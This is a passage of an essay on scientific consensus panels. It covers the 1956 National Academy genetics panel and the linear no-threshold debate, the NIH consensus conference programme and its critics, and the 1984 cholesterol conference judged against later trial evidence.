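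Crow assumed that visible disagreement makes people trust experts less. Dellsén, in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus*, argues that it can be a reason to trust them more on the points where they agree. He reasons that a group which agrees on an unjustified claim probably reaches agreement too easily, so it will tend to agree on related questions too. Suppose a reader thinks it 70 per cent likely that a panel's shared claim is justified. Suppose also that panels with justified claims disagree openly about related matters 80 per cent of the time, and panels with unjustified claims only 40 per cent. After seeing such a disagreement, the reader should raise the estimate to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.12), or about 82 per cent.

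On this argument, the panel would have strengthened its case for proportionality by printing the scattered estimates. But the argument only works if the members were free to disagree about proportionality, and they may not have been. According to Calabrese, the transcripts contain no debate about low doses. Alfred Sturtevant told the panel that he did not doubt linearity and that more evidence would only have "propaganda value" for people outside genetics. Ralph Singleton, a radiation geneticist who had said in 1955 that there was probably a safe level, sat on the Academy's agriculture panel instead. If organisers choose people who already share a belief, disagreement among those people about other matters does not make the belief more credible.

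### The charge of misconduct and the replies

Calabrese goes much further than Beatty, accusing the panel in *Cancer risk assessment foundation unraveling* (2015) of falsifying and fabricating the research record so that governments would accept the linear model. Calabrese and Giordano (2022), in *Ethical Issues in the US 1956 National Academy of Sciences BEAR I*, add that an outside writer drafted the panel's separate report to the public. Muller threatened to resign unless the Academy stopped presenting it as the panel's own work. Calabrese has a stake in the dispute because he has long studied hormesis, the idea that small doses of harmful agents can be beneficial. He also discloses past research funding from the US Air Force and the ExxonMobil Foundation, which he says he did not use for this work.

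Ralph Cicerone, the Academy's president, replied to an earlier article in which Calabrese had accused the Academy of misleading the world about cancer risk (*Letter from Ralph J Cicerone regarding Edward Calabrese’s paper*). Cicerone cited a later Academy review that supports the linear model, according to a letter by Doss, a medical physicist who opposes the model (*Adoption of linear no‑threshold model violated basic scientific principles and was harmful*, 2014). Cicerone's letter appeared before Calabrese published the count of nine estimates, so it does not address that charge. *Science*, which had printed the panel's report, rejected Calabrese's challenge to the report. Calabrese responded that the editors had treated his complaint as one based on newer biology (*Calabrese details reasons he is not satisfied with Science Magazine’s “final” answer*, Atomic Insights).

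Historians have described a scientific disagreement behind the panel's public unity. *Performing Anger*, a historian's chapter on Muller and Neel, follows their 1956 dispute over how to apply fruit-fly results to people. The dispute ended with a hastily called meeting at Oak Ridge, which left neither man's views much changed. In 2016, Jan Beyea offered other interpretations of the panel's conduct, and Calabrese answered with a detailed rebuttal that repeated the charge of misconduct.

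The letters show that the panel hid disagreement and printed a wrong count. Whether this was misconduct depends on how selective a summary may be and whether Crow had scientific grounds for his selection. His stated worry about readers' confidence counts against the most innocent explanation, but it does not show that he disbelieved the estimates he kept.

### Whether the panel was right about low doses

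None of this settles whether the linear model is correct. All nine geneticists had assumed linearity in their calculations, so the hidden estimates differed on the size of the damage, not on whether a safe dose exists. Printing them would have made the panel look less certain about its numbers, but would not have shown any support for a threshold.

The panel had contrary evidence to discuss, and experiments on fruit flies left the question less certain than the panel's wording suggested. In 1945 and 1946, Ernst Caspari gave female fruit flies carrying stored sperm 2.5 roentgens a day for three weeks, and his results supported a threshold. Muller had looked through the manuscript by November 1946 and thought the work important enough to repeat. A month later, in his Nobel lecture, he said there was "no escape from the conclusion that there is no threshold". Later attempts to repeat the experiment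 had problems with their control groups or gave results that the linear model did not predict.

Calabrese and Selby (2025), in *More fraudulent history of cancer risk assessment*, claim that the panel also relied on falsified mouse data that greatly exaggerated the hereditary risk. About forty radiation scientists answered a related letter by the two men. Their reply, *Response to Calabrese and Selby “Mistakes discovered”* (Little, Ainsbury and colleagues), says that the modern model rests mainly on human cancer data, including direct evidence of extra leukaemia and thyroid cancer after childhood doses below 100 milligray. It allows for some curvature in the response but finds little or no evidence of a threshold. Beyea (2016), in *The linear no-threshold theory*, likewise cites studies of atomic-bomb survivors and several hundred thousand radiation workers. The opposing letter under that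 title in Physics Today argues that cells repair the damage and that the survivor data suggest a threshold.

The human evidence favours the linear model, at least as an approximation, down to doses near the panel's limit of 10 roentgens. Far below that, the effects are too small for existing studies to distinguish a straight line from a slight curve. But this evidence concerns cancer in exposed people, while the panel was asked about harm to their descendants. Little and colleagues do not address whether Russell's mouse data were sound or whether the panel reported its estimates honestly, and the cancer findings do not depend on either question.

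### What followed in research and regulation

The panel asked for a large and stable increase in genetics funding. The report's effect on funding is hard to judge because some of the growth was already under way. The Atomic Energy Commission was spending about $2 million a year on genetics through some 55 contracts. In December 1955, six months before the report appeared, its advisers had approved an expansion of the Oak Ridge mouse programme to study lower doses. According to Calabrese, Weaver later gave up the chair so that he could award Rockefeller grants to panel members without an obvious conflict of interest.

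Calabrese credits the report with a far larger effect. In his account, advisory bodies soon extended the linear model from heredity to cancer, and regulators then applied it to chemicals as well as radiation. Crow carried the idea forward as chair of the genetics subcommittee of the Academy's next major review, in 1972. But the case for applying the model to cancer also had a separate source, an analysis of leukaemia in people exposed to radiation that the geneticist Edward Lewis published in May 1957. It was the first serious challenge to the belief in a safe dose for cancer. The linear model might well have reached cancer regulation without the 1956 panel, though probably with less authority.

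Little and colleagues trace the model's use in radiation protection to mid-1960s publications by the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which recommends exposure limits. In 1965 the commission wrote that nobody knew whether a threshold existed and that it saw "no practical alternative" to assuming a linear relationship. It added that the assumption might be wrong but was unlikely to lead to an underestimate of the risk. Crow had feared that admitting so much doubt would make readers lose confidence in the geneticists. Yet the commission admitted its doubt in a single paragraph, and radiation protection still uses the assumption sixty years later.

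## The consensus conferences of the US National Institutes of Health

Most of the geneticists on the 1956 panel were judging a question from their own field, and some hoped the answer would bring the field money. In 1977 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, began a programme of consensus conferences. It tried to avoid that problem by giving each medical question to a panel of people who did not work on it.

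According to McClimans's review of *Making Medical Knowledge*, Congress worried that doctors were slow to take up treatments developed at taxpayers' expense. NIH wanted to speed up adoption without appearing to regulate how doctors practised. *Between Bench and Bedside* (2018), a history of the conference programme, describes its administrators seeking this balance throughout. The first conference recommended routine mammography for women over fifty, according to NIH.

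### From topic to press conference

Planning a conference took 12 to 15 months. NIH's own institutes suggested most of the topics, but other agencies, Congress and outside organisations could too. The Institute of Medicine's 1990 review, *Consensus Development at the NIH*, lists the selection criteria. A topic had to matter to public health and be scientifically controversial, and there had to be enough evidence for a panel to clarify it on technical grounds. A planning committee of NIH staff, outside experts and the future chair then drafted the questions and proposed the panel and the speakers.

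In the programme's last years, each panel had 12 to 16 unpaid members, according to NIH's *About the Consensus Development Program*. They included practising doctors, statisticians, trial researchers, representatives of the public, and others such as ethicists or lawyers. Members could not work for the federal health department or have a financial or research interest in the topic. They could know something about it, but could not have published on it or stated an opinion in public. About 21 speakers gave evidence. Three presented a systematic review of the research, which the panel had received six weeks earlier. The others were specialists, who could hold strong views.

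The speakers, the panel and the audience discussed the evidence for a day and a half. On the second afternoon the panel withdrew to write its statement, often working late into the night. The next morning it presented the draft to the audience, considered their comments in private and met the press. Over the following six weeks it could correct errors and improve the wording but not change the findings.

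The panel had less than a day to agree on a text about a subject new to many of its members. Members who still had doubts at midnight had a strong reason to drop them. A panel that could not agree could publish a minority opinion, but the Institute of Medicine found that panels had done so only twice by 1990. The members had also all heard the same speakers in the same order, which would tend to correlate their errors.

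### Who chose the questions and the speakers

Paul Wortman, Amiram Vinokur and Lee Sechrest of the University of Michigan evaluated eight conferences held between 1980 and 1982 and concluded that selection was the programme's major problem. *Consensus Development in Biomedicine* (Markle and Chubin, 1987) gives some figures from their 1982 report. Only 5 of the 84 questions put to panels dealt with a social issue: three economic, one legal and one ethical. Harvard, Johns Hopkins and the Mayo medical school each had a member on more than half of the panels. Seven of twelve panels included a lawyer, ethicist or other non-medical professional, but five of those seven received no questions on such matters.

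An impartial panel could still give an unhelpful answer, because it answered only the questions it received. Jacoby (1993), in *Consensus Development at NIH*, gives the example of a 1987 conference on magnetic resonance imaging. The panel assessed whether the scans were safe and effective, while policymakers mainly wanted to know whether they were worth the cost. In 1984, another panel compared amputation with limb-sparing surgery for certain cancers but avoided the question of patients' quality of life.

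The choice of speakers could bias a conference more directly. According to Jacoby, supporters of chemotherapy were well represented at a 1985 meeting on breast cancer but its opponents were not, and a 1984 conference on cholesterol was similarly unbalanced. He adds that several chairs were researching their conference's topic or had taken a public position on it. The experiment with English doctors gives some support to keeping specialists off the panel, since groups made up only of general practitioners agreed with the research more often than mixed groups did. But NIH panels learned much of what they knew about the evidence from specialists whom the planning committee had picked, so the selection problem had moved from the panel to the list of speakers. The makeup of panels is still in dispute in medicine, as the title of Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024), *Panel stacking is a threat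 to consensus statement validity*, shows.

The programme also produced statements limited to what every panel member could accept. Jacoby describes a 1992 statement on removing gall bladders by keyhole surgery, which was then spreading quickly. The panel endorsed the operation as largely safe in the hands of a competent surgeon. It did not address the complications or say how a patient could find such a surgeon.

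The Institute of Medicine's reviewers, who themselves had only a one-day meeting and some conference calls, proposed remedies for much of this. They recommended that each panel agree on a definition of consensus before it began, and print it. Evidence should come with grades for quality and, where possible, a statistical analysis that combines the studies. Statements should include well-reasoned minority opinions, or say that there were none, which would have helped readers tell real agreement from masked disagreement. The reviewers also wanted an outside council to help choose topics, and fewer conferences if there was not enough money to do them all properly.

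### Liver transplants in 1983

One conference did take up a question that was still open. Of the 170 patients who received liver transplants from the surgeon Thomas Starzl and his team between 1963 and 1979, 32 per cent lived for at least a year. With a new drug, cyclosporine, the figure rose to 70 per cent for the 40 transplants of 1980 and 1981. The federal insurance programme Medicare did not pay for experimental procedures, so it had to decide whether liver transplantation was still experimental.

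NIH's specialists on liver disease opposed holding a conference because they thought there was too little data. The surgeon general and members of Congress pressed for action, and news stories about dying children added to the pressure. An NIH official told Markle and Chubin, "It's being held because it's a political request." Markle and Chubin argue that such conferences keep controversy under control instead of resolving it, by presenting uncertain science as officially agreed.

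Jacoby considers the same conference a rare success. Both sides were well represented, the panel received an analysis of the evidence well in advance, and Medicare agreed to pay for transplants soon after the statement appeared. The two accounts are compatible. Politics explains why NIH held the conference in 1983, but that does not mean the panel weighed the evidence badly. Because an agency was waiting for the answer, the statement's effect is unusually easy to trace.

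### Whether the experts had already agreed

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues in *The Social Epistemology of NIH Consensus Conferences* (2007) that most of the conferences came too late to settle anything, because specialists had usually reached agreement before the panel met. In her view, the conference then gave their conclusion authority and spread it to doctors, insurers and the public. John Ferguson, who directed the programme for many years, wrote in 1993 that the organisers often knew the likely outcome and used the conference to inform the medical community.

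Several of Jacoby's examples fit this. Hospitals had widely adopted CAT scanners before the 1981 conference on them, and clinicians had turned against radical mastectomy before panels considered it in 1979 and 1980. In the 2000s NIH commissioned an evidence report before each conference. McClimans, summarising Solomon's later book, says that this report more or less determined the consensus, because a panel that said more would have gone beyond the evidence.

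A conference might not resolve disagreements among specialists. In 1997 a panel found that the data did not support mammography for all women in their forties. The Cancer Letter's *Mammography Screening For Ages 40-49 Not Supported By Data, NIH Panel Says* included the headline "More Discord Than Consensus".

The programme's rules made conferences likely to come late, because a topic needed a body of evidence and a conference needed a year of planning. The purpose of the conferences also changed. In 1978 NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, said they were meant "to hasten resolution of scientific issues". By the end, according to NIH, it held them when strong evidence existed but had not reached ordinary practice. A conference held after specialists had agreed would fail by Fredrickson's standard, but it could succeed by the later one if it changed what doctors did. NIH's history of its prevention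 office credits the conferences with a major influence on breast cancer screening, knee replacement and the use of steroids before premature births, though NIH gives no figures for this. The Institute of Medicine, however, noted doubts about whether clinicians knew of the statements or acted on them.

Solomon also questions whether the meetings were a good way to reach a judgement. In a passage quoted in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, she says the design guarded only against government pressure, commercial pressure and the panel members' own past research, leaving members open to the influence of persuasive speakers, the order of the talks, peer pressure and lack of sleep. She would rather combine views that members had given independently, or have statisticians analyse all the studies together. She adds that nobody ever checked whether the conferences gave more accurate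 answers than these methods would have.

Laszlo Kosolosky and Jeroen Van Bouwel reply in *Explicating different ways of consensus making* that Solomon examined only two of more than 157 conferences and did not explain why those two were typical. They also think that a consensus statement should be judged on more than its accuracy. It has to answer its users' questions, just as a metro map distorts distances but shows passengers where to change trains. Even when studies agree, they may leave those questions open.

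They also ask why, if conferences only announce an existing consensus, the 1977 American panel recommended mammography for women over fifty while a 1983 Danish conference did not recommend general screening even for that group. This point is weaker, because the two meetings were six years apart and Solomon has suggested that countries with different resources and values may reasonably make different recommendations from the same research.

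### The ulcer conference of 1994

One of Solomon's two examples is the February 1994 conference on the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*. She says it took place after the important clinical trials, when researchers and many prominent clinicians already agreed that doctors should treat ulcers with antibiotics. The panel's main recommendation was to give antibiotics to infected ulcer patients, so on this point the conference added authority but no new knowledge.

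The planners had asked six questions, however, and the panel's answers, as reported in *Explicating different ways of consensus making*, differed from one group of patients to another:

| Infected patients | The panel's advice | Research it asked for |
|---|---|---|
| With an ulcer | Give antibiotics as well as drugs that reduce acid, at the first attack or a later one | An animal model, which researchers lacked, would help to establish the cause |
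| With indigestion but no ulcer | No convincing data to support routine treatment | Controlled studies that follow patients over time |
| With no ulcer and no symptoms | Too little data to justify treatment to prevent ulcers or cancer | Studies of who develops stomach cancer, and of early changes that may lead to it |

Kosolosky and Van Bouwel take the second and third rows as evidence that the conference did more than repeat what specialists had said. The panel identified where evidence was lacking and turned patients' unanswered questions into proposals for research. A trial directly testing whether antibiotics prevent stomach cancer would have been long and costly, so the panel suggested measuring the intermediate changes thought to lead to cancer.

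Solomon seems to be right about the treatment of ulcers. The other two groups of patients are harder to judge, because neither side offers a record of what specialists thought about them before the meeting. The speakers may have arrived with these limits in mind, and the panel may only have written them down. Even so, the statement was firm where the trials were strong and openly uncertain elsewhere, so it was neither lowest-common-denominator wording nor like the estimates of the 1956 geneticists, which did not make that distinction.

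The case also shows an advantage of holding a conference late. If NIH had held one on the cause of ulcers in 1984, most of the available speakers would have blamed excess acid, and a panel of outsiders would probably have endorsed their view. That might have made it harder to fund the trials that later showed it was wrong. The requirement for a solid body of evidence kept the panel from leading the field, but it also prevented an early official endorsement of a mistaken theory.

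Solomon's other example is a 2002 conference on hepatitis C, which she says repeated what the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had announced the year before. Kosolosky and Van Bouwel answer that FDA approval may show only that a drug works better than a placebo, whereas the panel had to say which treatment worked best. The panel chose a longer-acting form of interferon combined with the antiviral drug ribavirin. Members of the audience commented on the draft more than fifty times, and some objected that its data were out of date. *Questions médicales controversées, déclarations de consensus et participation du public* takes a middle position between the philosophers and proposes studying the old conferences to find out how the public sessions changed the final advice. That would be a better test than either side's examples, because it would compare a panel's text before and after outsiders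 had criticised it.

### Why NIH ended the programme

In January 2012 NIH merged the office that ran the conferences into its Office of Disease Prevention, citing "operational efficiencies", and said that it expected to hold fewer conferences. The last one listed in NIH's *Previous Conference Statements* took place in March 2013 and dealt with diabetes in pregnancy. NIH formally retired the programme that year, after it had produced more than 160 statements.

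NIH's *Consensus Development Program* attributes the end of the programme to the growing number of other organisations reviewing medical evidence, from few in 1977 to many by 2013. Its examples include the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention, and the Cochrane Collaboration, which publishes systematic reviews. Money may also have been a factor, since the minutes of NIH's *Council of Councils Meeting* (2013) record a 5 per cent budget cut that year, though NIH does not connect the cut with the decision to end the programme.

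NIH's explanation fits Solomon's criticism fairly well. Once a systematic review had answered the question, it was hard to justify an expensive meeting to agree with the answer. The successor programme, Pathways to Prevention, leaves treatment recommendations to others and concentrates on identifying gaps in research, the part of the earlier work that bears on research agendas.

### Whether research money followed

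NIH was well placed to act on its panels' lists of research gaps because it could fund the missing studies itself. Portnoy and colleagues (2007) tried to measure whether it did. For six topics on which NIH had held conferences between 1998 and 2001, they counted the research projects it funded in the three years before each conference and the three years after. The total rose 66 per cent, from 103 to 171. NIH staff attributed 67 projects to the conferences. Portnoy and colleagues concluded that the programme had stimulated research.

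Growth in NIH's budget could explain much of the increase. Congress roughly doubled the budget between the fiscal years 1998 and 2003, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. That is growth of about 15 per cent a year, or 52 per cent over three years. If a topic's projects had grown at the same rate, 103 would have become about 156 without a conference, which accounts for 53 of the 68 extra projects. This estimate is rough, because grants also became larger, so the number of projects probably grew more slowly than the money, and some of the years in the study fell outside the doubling.

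The study had no comparison topics that could have separated the two effects. A 20 per cent rise in projects on six similar subjects without a conference would have supported the case for the programme, while a 60 per cent rise would have left almost none of the increase to credit to it.

Attention deficit disorder accounted for 38 of the 68 extra projects, while the other five topics gained an average of six each over three years. Public argument about the diagnosis and about giving stimulants to children was already intense when NIH held its conference in 1998, and could have led to both the conference and the grants.

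The number of projects that staff attributed to the conferences, 67, happens to be almost the same as the increase of 68, but the two figures measure different things. Staff might credit a conference with a project that NIH would have funded anyway, and such a project adds nothing to the increase. Portnoy and colleagues also compared the 67 with all 103 earlier projects. That comparison does not measure growth, because the earlier projects were counted regardless of what had prompted them.

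The mean response rate among the staff was only 41 per cent. Those who did not reply may have known of other projects that a conference had inspired, in which case the count of 67 is too low, or they may have seen no connection and not bothered to answer. Staff who replied had to judge what had influenced a grant some years earlier, and they worked for the agency that had paid for the conference.

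The way NIH chose its topics makes cause and effect even harder to separate. The institutes that awarded the grants also suggested most of the topics, and an institute already planning to spend more on a disease might well propose a conference on it. Jacoby says that NIH picked topics to suit its research interests, and that critics thought some conferences served largely to promote new technology and justify further research.

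The conferences may still have affected research. A panel's request for a particular study could easily have helped an applicant win a grant, and some of the 67 projects probably began that way. The panels' lists of requested studies would allow a sharper test than a count of everything funded on a topic. The 1994 ulcer panel, for example, asked for studies of the early changes that lead to stomach cancer. If NIH was quicker or more likely to fund the listed studies than equally promising unlisted ones, the difference would be hard to attribute to a growing budget.

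## The 1984 conference on cholesterol and heart disease

Coronary heart disease develops when fatty deposits containing cholesterol narrow the arteries that supply the heart. People with more cholesterol in their blood have more heart attacks, and saturated fat, which comes mainly from meat and dairy products, raises blood cholesterol. By the late 1970s most researchers accepted each of these links but still disagreed about whether healthy people would have fewer heart attacks if they changed their diet. In December 1984 NIH put the question to one of its consensus panels. Researchers can now check each part of the panel's answer against forty years of later trials.

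### A cautious board and a drug trial

In 1977 a US Senate committee published *Dietary Goals for the United States*, which urged Americans to cut fat from about 40 to 30 per cent of their calories, saturated fat to 10 per cent, and cholesterol to about 300 milligrams a day. The Department of Agriculture issued similar advice in 1980. Three months later the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences, a group of a dozen nutrition experts, disagreed with both in *Toward Healthful Diets*. The board told healthy Americans to watch their weight and declined to advise the general public to cut cholesterol.

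The press was hostile. Gary Taubes, a journalist and critic of low-fat advice, writes in *The Soft Science of Dietary Fat* (2001) that someone at the Department of Agriculture leaked that the board's chair and another member consulted for food companies, and that industry donations funded the board. These ties justified checking the board's reasoning, but exposing them did not supply the missing evidence about diet.

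That evidence was hard to get. People in a diet trial know what they are eating, and the effect on any one person is so small that a trial would need to follow tens of thousands of people for years. In 1971 an NIH task force estimated that such a trial would cost $1 billion. NIH paid for several smaller studies instead. One of them, the Coronary Primary Prevention Trial, tested cholestyramine, a cholesterol-lowering drug that can be compared with a placebo.

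*Historical Review of the Use of Relative Risk Statistics* recounts that the investigators screened about half a million middle-aged men and enrolled 3,806 whose cholesterol was in roughly the top 5 per cent. All received advice on a cholesterol-lowering diet. Half then took the drug and half a placebo for an average of 7.4 years, and neither the men nor their doctors knew who was taking which. In January 1984 the investigators reported that the drug had lowered cholesterol by about 9 per cent more than the placebo. In the placebo group 8.6 per cent had a heart attack or died of one, compared with 7.0 per cent in the drug group. Heart attacks killed 2.0 per cent of the placebo group and 1.6 per cent of the drug group. Deaths from all causes hardly differed, with 71 in the placebo group and 68 in the drug group.

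The investigators presented the main result as a 19 per cent reduction in risk, a fall of 1.6 percentage points from 8.6 per cent. This result also means that about 63 men had to take the drug for seven years to prevent one heart attack. Both figures are correct, but the second depends on how much risk people start with. Among people with a quarter of these men's risk, the same 19 per cent reduction would prevent one heart attack for every 250 people treated.

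### From a drug for some men to a diet for everyone

| | The trial | The panel's general advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | Middle-aged men with cholesterol of at least 265 mg per decilitre | All Americans over the age of two |
| Treatment | A drug, added to a diet that both groups followed | Less fat, less saturated fat and less cholesterol in food |
| Comparison | A placebo | None |

The panel also set individual cholesterol goals of 200 mg per decilitre for adults over 30 and 180 for younger ones. It classed a quarter of adults as at moderate or high risk because of their cholesterol. It advised doctors to treat these people with diet first and to consider drugs only for those at highest risk who did not respond.

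Basil Rifkind, an official at NIH's heart institute who helped to lead the trial, chaired the committee that planned the conference. In *Diet, cholesterol and coronary heart disease*, Rifkind (1987) defended applying the drug trial's results to diet. The panel, he wrote, had reviewed genetic, animal and population studies as well as the trial. Among more than 350,000 men screened for another study, deaths from heart disease rose steadily with cholesterol from about 170 mg per decilitre upwards, so he thought it reasonable to expect a benefit from lowering cholesterol at levels well below 265. He also cited a pooled analysis of earlier randomised trials, in which a 10 per cent fall in cholesterol was associated with a 15 per cent fall in risk in the diet trials and a 21 per cent fall in the drug trials. From this evidence he drew the rule of thumb that lowering a person's cholesterol by 1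 per cent lowers their risk by about 2 per cent.

The panel had some evidence about diet, but it was weaker than the evidence about the drug, because the 15 per cent figure had a standard error of 6 points and was consistent with a true effect anywhere from about 3 to 27 per cent. One of the best results for diet came from Oslo, where men had 47 per cent fewer heart attacks, but the researchers had also urged them to stop smoking. The Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which cost $115 million and combined diet with other changes, found no benefit. Rifkind blamed the difference in cholesterol between its two groups, which was only 2 or 3 per cent. He conceded that decisions about diet would have to be made "without direct stringent experimental proof", because nobody was going to run the definitive trial.

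The statement's wording partly reflected this difference in strength. In *Lowering blood cholesterol to prevent heart disease* (1985), the panel had no doubt that changes in diet would lower blood cholesterol, but it predicted only "with reasonable assurance" that this would protect people from heart disease. It still advised almost the whole population to change their diet, and did not mention that any of the speakers had opposed this advice. Taubes joins two of the panel's sentences when he quotes it as having "no doubt" that low-fat diets would protect everyone over the age of two.

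### The dissenters and the organisers

Rifkind's committee chose Daniel Steinberg, a biochemist who had helped to lead the same trial, to chair the panel. The rules NIH described in the programme's last years would have excluded him from serving, because they barred anyone who had published on the topic. The twenty speakers included a few sceptics. Two of them, the British cardiologist Michael Oliver and Edward Ahrens, who studied fat metabolism at Rockefeller University, published their objections in *The Lancet* in 1985.

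In "Consensus or nonsensus conferences on coronary heart disease", Oliver complained that the organisers had picked panel members who would predictably find American cholesterol levels too high. Ahrens accepted that people at high risk gained from lowering their cholesterol but thought it unclear whether anyone else would. He objected that the statement "promises benefits without giving the evidence to back up that promise". He had long worried that changing the fats people ate might do harm elsewhere in the body, because fats are a main component of cell membranes.

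Neither man rejected the drug trial. Oliver had welcomed it in 1984 as clear evidence that reducing very high cholesterol prevents heart disease, and Rifkind quotes this remark against the critics. The remark also supports Oliver's complaint, because it suggests that he objected to how far the panel had extended the result.

In *Consensus conference on cholesterol and heart disease* (1985), Jacoby, Rose and Steinberg denied that the conclusion had been fixed in advance. They argued that the process reviews the available evidence and leaves room for disagreement. Eight years later, Jacoby listed the cholesterol conference among those with an unbalanced set of speakers. Steinberg continued to defend the result. In a 1989 letter quoted by the Los Angeles Times that year, he put agreement with the treatment guidelines at "98-plus percent" of experts and said that a handful of sceptics were not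 necessarily right. He also argued that with 500,000 fatal heart attacks a year, even a small percentage effect would save many people.

Steinberg's last argument strongly supports giving advice before the evidence is complete, provided the advice does no harm. His estimate of agreement is harder to use, because he made it five years after the conference, about guidelines that had grown out of it. In *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part IV*, Steinberg (2006) recalls that most clinicians were still unpersuaded in the early 1980s. He also told Taubes that if there had been a true consensus, "you wouldn't have had to have a consensus conference". Rifkind's point that more than forty official bodies had given similar dietary advice has a similar weakness, because those bodies had mostly read the same studies and were equivalent to far fewer than forty independent judges.

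### What the conference set in motion

In November 1985 the heart institute launched the National Cholesterol Education Program, modelled on its campaign against high blood pressure. Its coordinating committee represented two dozen organisations, including the American Medical Association and the American Heart Association. Under guidelines published in 1988, doctors were to classify every adult over 20 by cholesterol level, with less than 200 mg per decilitre as desirable and 240 or more as high. Critics estimated that following the guidelines in full would cost $6 billion to $11.5 billion a year for drugs, plus $13 billion for the first round of testing and monitoring.

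In 1990 the programme extended its dietary advice to all Americans, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. Urges Cholesterol Cut Even if Disease Risk Is Low*. The limits were 30 per cent of calories from fat, less than 10 per cent from saturated fat and under 300 milligrams of cholesterol a day. One egg yolk contains 213 milligrams. These limits were almost exactly the Senate committee's from 1977, though the trial and the conference had since given them much more authority. The programme also predicted that heart disease could fall by 20 per cent in a decade, which by Rifkind's rule would require the average American's cholesterol to fall by 10 per cent.

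Panels outside the programme drew narrower conclusions from the evidence. The Canadian Task Force's *Lowering the Blood Total Cholesterol Level to Prevent Coronary Heart Disease* (1993) found too little evidence to recommend for or against testing everyone, and fair evidence for a fat-modified diet in men aged 30 to 59 with raised cholesterol. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *High Blood Cholesterol and Other Lipid Abnormalities* (1996) recommended regular testing for men from 35 to 65 and women from 45 to 65. According to Steinberg's *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part III* (2005), little changed in clinics until the 1990s. Americans did cut the share of their calories from fat, from over 40 per cent to 34, but Taubes dates the start of that decline to the early 1970s, so the conference can't have started it.

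### Whether rival ideas lost their funding

Critics of the cholesterol hypothesis often say that researchers with other explanations could not get grants. The evidence that the conference caused this is mostly testimony, and the best-known case is older than the conference. Kilmer McCully, a Harvard pathologist who blamed the amino acid homocysteine for artery disease, lost his post at the end of the 1970s, by his own account because of his theory. When researchers later tested the theory in large trials, vitamins lowered patients' homocysteine but did not prevent heart attacks.

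Documents show bias of other kinds. In the mid-1960s the sugar industry paid Harvard nutritionists for reviews that blamed fat and played down sugar, according to *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), a review by critics of the cholesterol hypothesis. It acknowledges that some historians think the industry merely exploited a preference the researchers already had. In *Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease* (1992), the Danish sceptic Uffe Ravnskov examined 22 trials and found that researchers had cited those considered supportive almost six times as often as the others. Selective citation could easily influence a grant committee, but Ravnskov did not look at grants.

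Some of NIH's spending counts against the claim. It put more than $100 million into three long-running Harvard studies, whose results suggested that total fat intake is unrelated to heart disease. In 1990 NIH's heart institute held a meeting on the awkward finding that people with very low cholesterol died more often in some studies. *Report of the Conference on Low Blood Cholesterol* combined results from 19 studies. In 1992 NIH held another consensus conference, *Triglyceride, High Density Lipoprotein, and Coronary Heart Disease*, about other fats in the blood. Walter Willett, who spoke for the Harvard studies, complained that the government ignored their results when it wrote its dietary guidelines, a complaint about how the research was used rather than how it was funded.

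NIH had also made its largest commitment to cholesterol research well before 1984. The heart institute's director told the Senate committee in 1977 that the institute was already spending $300 million to find out whether eating less fat or lowering cholesterol prevented heart attacks. To show that the conference deprived rival hypotheses of funding, someone would have to compare how often NIH funded equally well-rated proposals on them before and after it. Nobody seems to have done this. Money for unpopular ideas may well have been scarce, but the surviving evidence is not enough to separate the effect of the consensus statement from that of two decades of earlier opinion.

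### What later trials found

The panel's central claim has held up very well. Statins, which reached the market in 1987, lower cholesterol much more than cholestyramine does. In 2010 the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration combined 26 trials with about 170,000 participants. Heart attacks, strokes and similar events fell by about a fifth for every 39 mg per decilitre reduction in LDL, the main harmful form of cholesterol. The group's later analyses found similar proportional benefits in women and in people at lower risk, both of whom the 1984 trial had left out. Newer drugs that lower LDL in other ways also prevent heart attacks, so the benefit is not limited to statins. Steinberg subtitled his history of the 1984 trial "ends it—almost", and in *An interpretive history of the cholesterol controversy, part V* (2006) he credited statins with ending the controversy.

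The statin trials also resolved most of the worry about low cholesterol. Taubes reported that men with cholesterol below 160 mg per decilitre tended to die early of cancer and other diseases, and that Rifkind thought existing illness had lowered their cholesterol. If low cholesterol itself caused these deaths, drugs that lower it should increase them, but in the combined trials they did not.

The advice to cut total fat has done much worse. The Women's Health Initiative assigned nearly 49,000 older American women to either intensive counselling on a low-fat diet or their usual diet. After about eight years, the researchers found no significant difference in heart disease. The low-fat diet had lowered the women's LDL by less than 4 mg per decilitre, or under 2 per cent of their total cholesterol, so Rifkind's rule would predict about 3 per cent fewer heart attacks. The trial's estimate was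 also 3 per cent fewer, with a margin from 10 per cent fewer to 6 per cent more. The result is therefore consistent with the cholesterol hypothesis, though critics often cite it as a refutation. The diet failed mainly because it hardly changed cholesterol, and such advice would fail in a whole population for the same reason.

Researchers still disagree about saturated fat. A German review, *Saturated fatty acids and cardiovascular risk*, argues that the controlled diet trials, taken together, contradicted the case against it. But a 2020 Cochrane review found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced cardiovascular events by about 17 per cent, with little or no effect on deaths. The benefit seems to depend a good deal on what people eat instead. Diet can also help without changing cholesterol. In a French trial of 605 heart attack survivors, described by Taubes, those on a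 Mediterranean diet had 14 heart attacks and cardiac deaths, compared with 44 in the other group, although the two groups had nearly identical cholesterol levels.

Official dietary guidelines have since dropped some of the old limits. The 2005 edition replaced the 30 per cent ceiling on fat with a range of 20 to 35 per cent. The edition that followed the 2015 review removed the 300-milligram limit on dietary cholesterol, which affects most people's blood cholesterol less than saturated fat does, but still advised people to eat little cholesterol. The January 2026 edition recommends full-fat dairy products but keeps the limit on saturated fat at 10 per cent of calories. In their 2025 update on treatment, European cardiologists again set stricter LDL targets for patients at higher risk. *Pushing the limits of LDL cholesterol* (2025) describes agreement on LDL's role in heart disease and continuing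 debate about how far to lower it.

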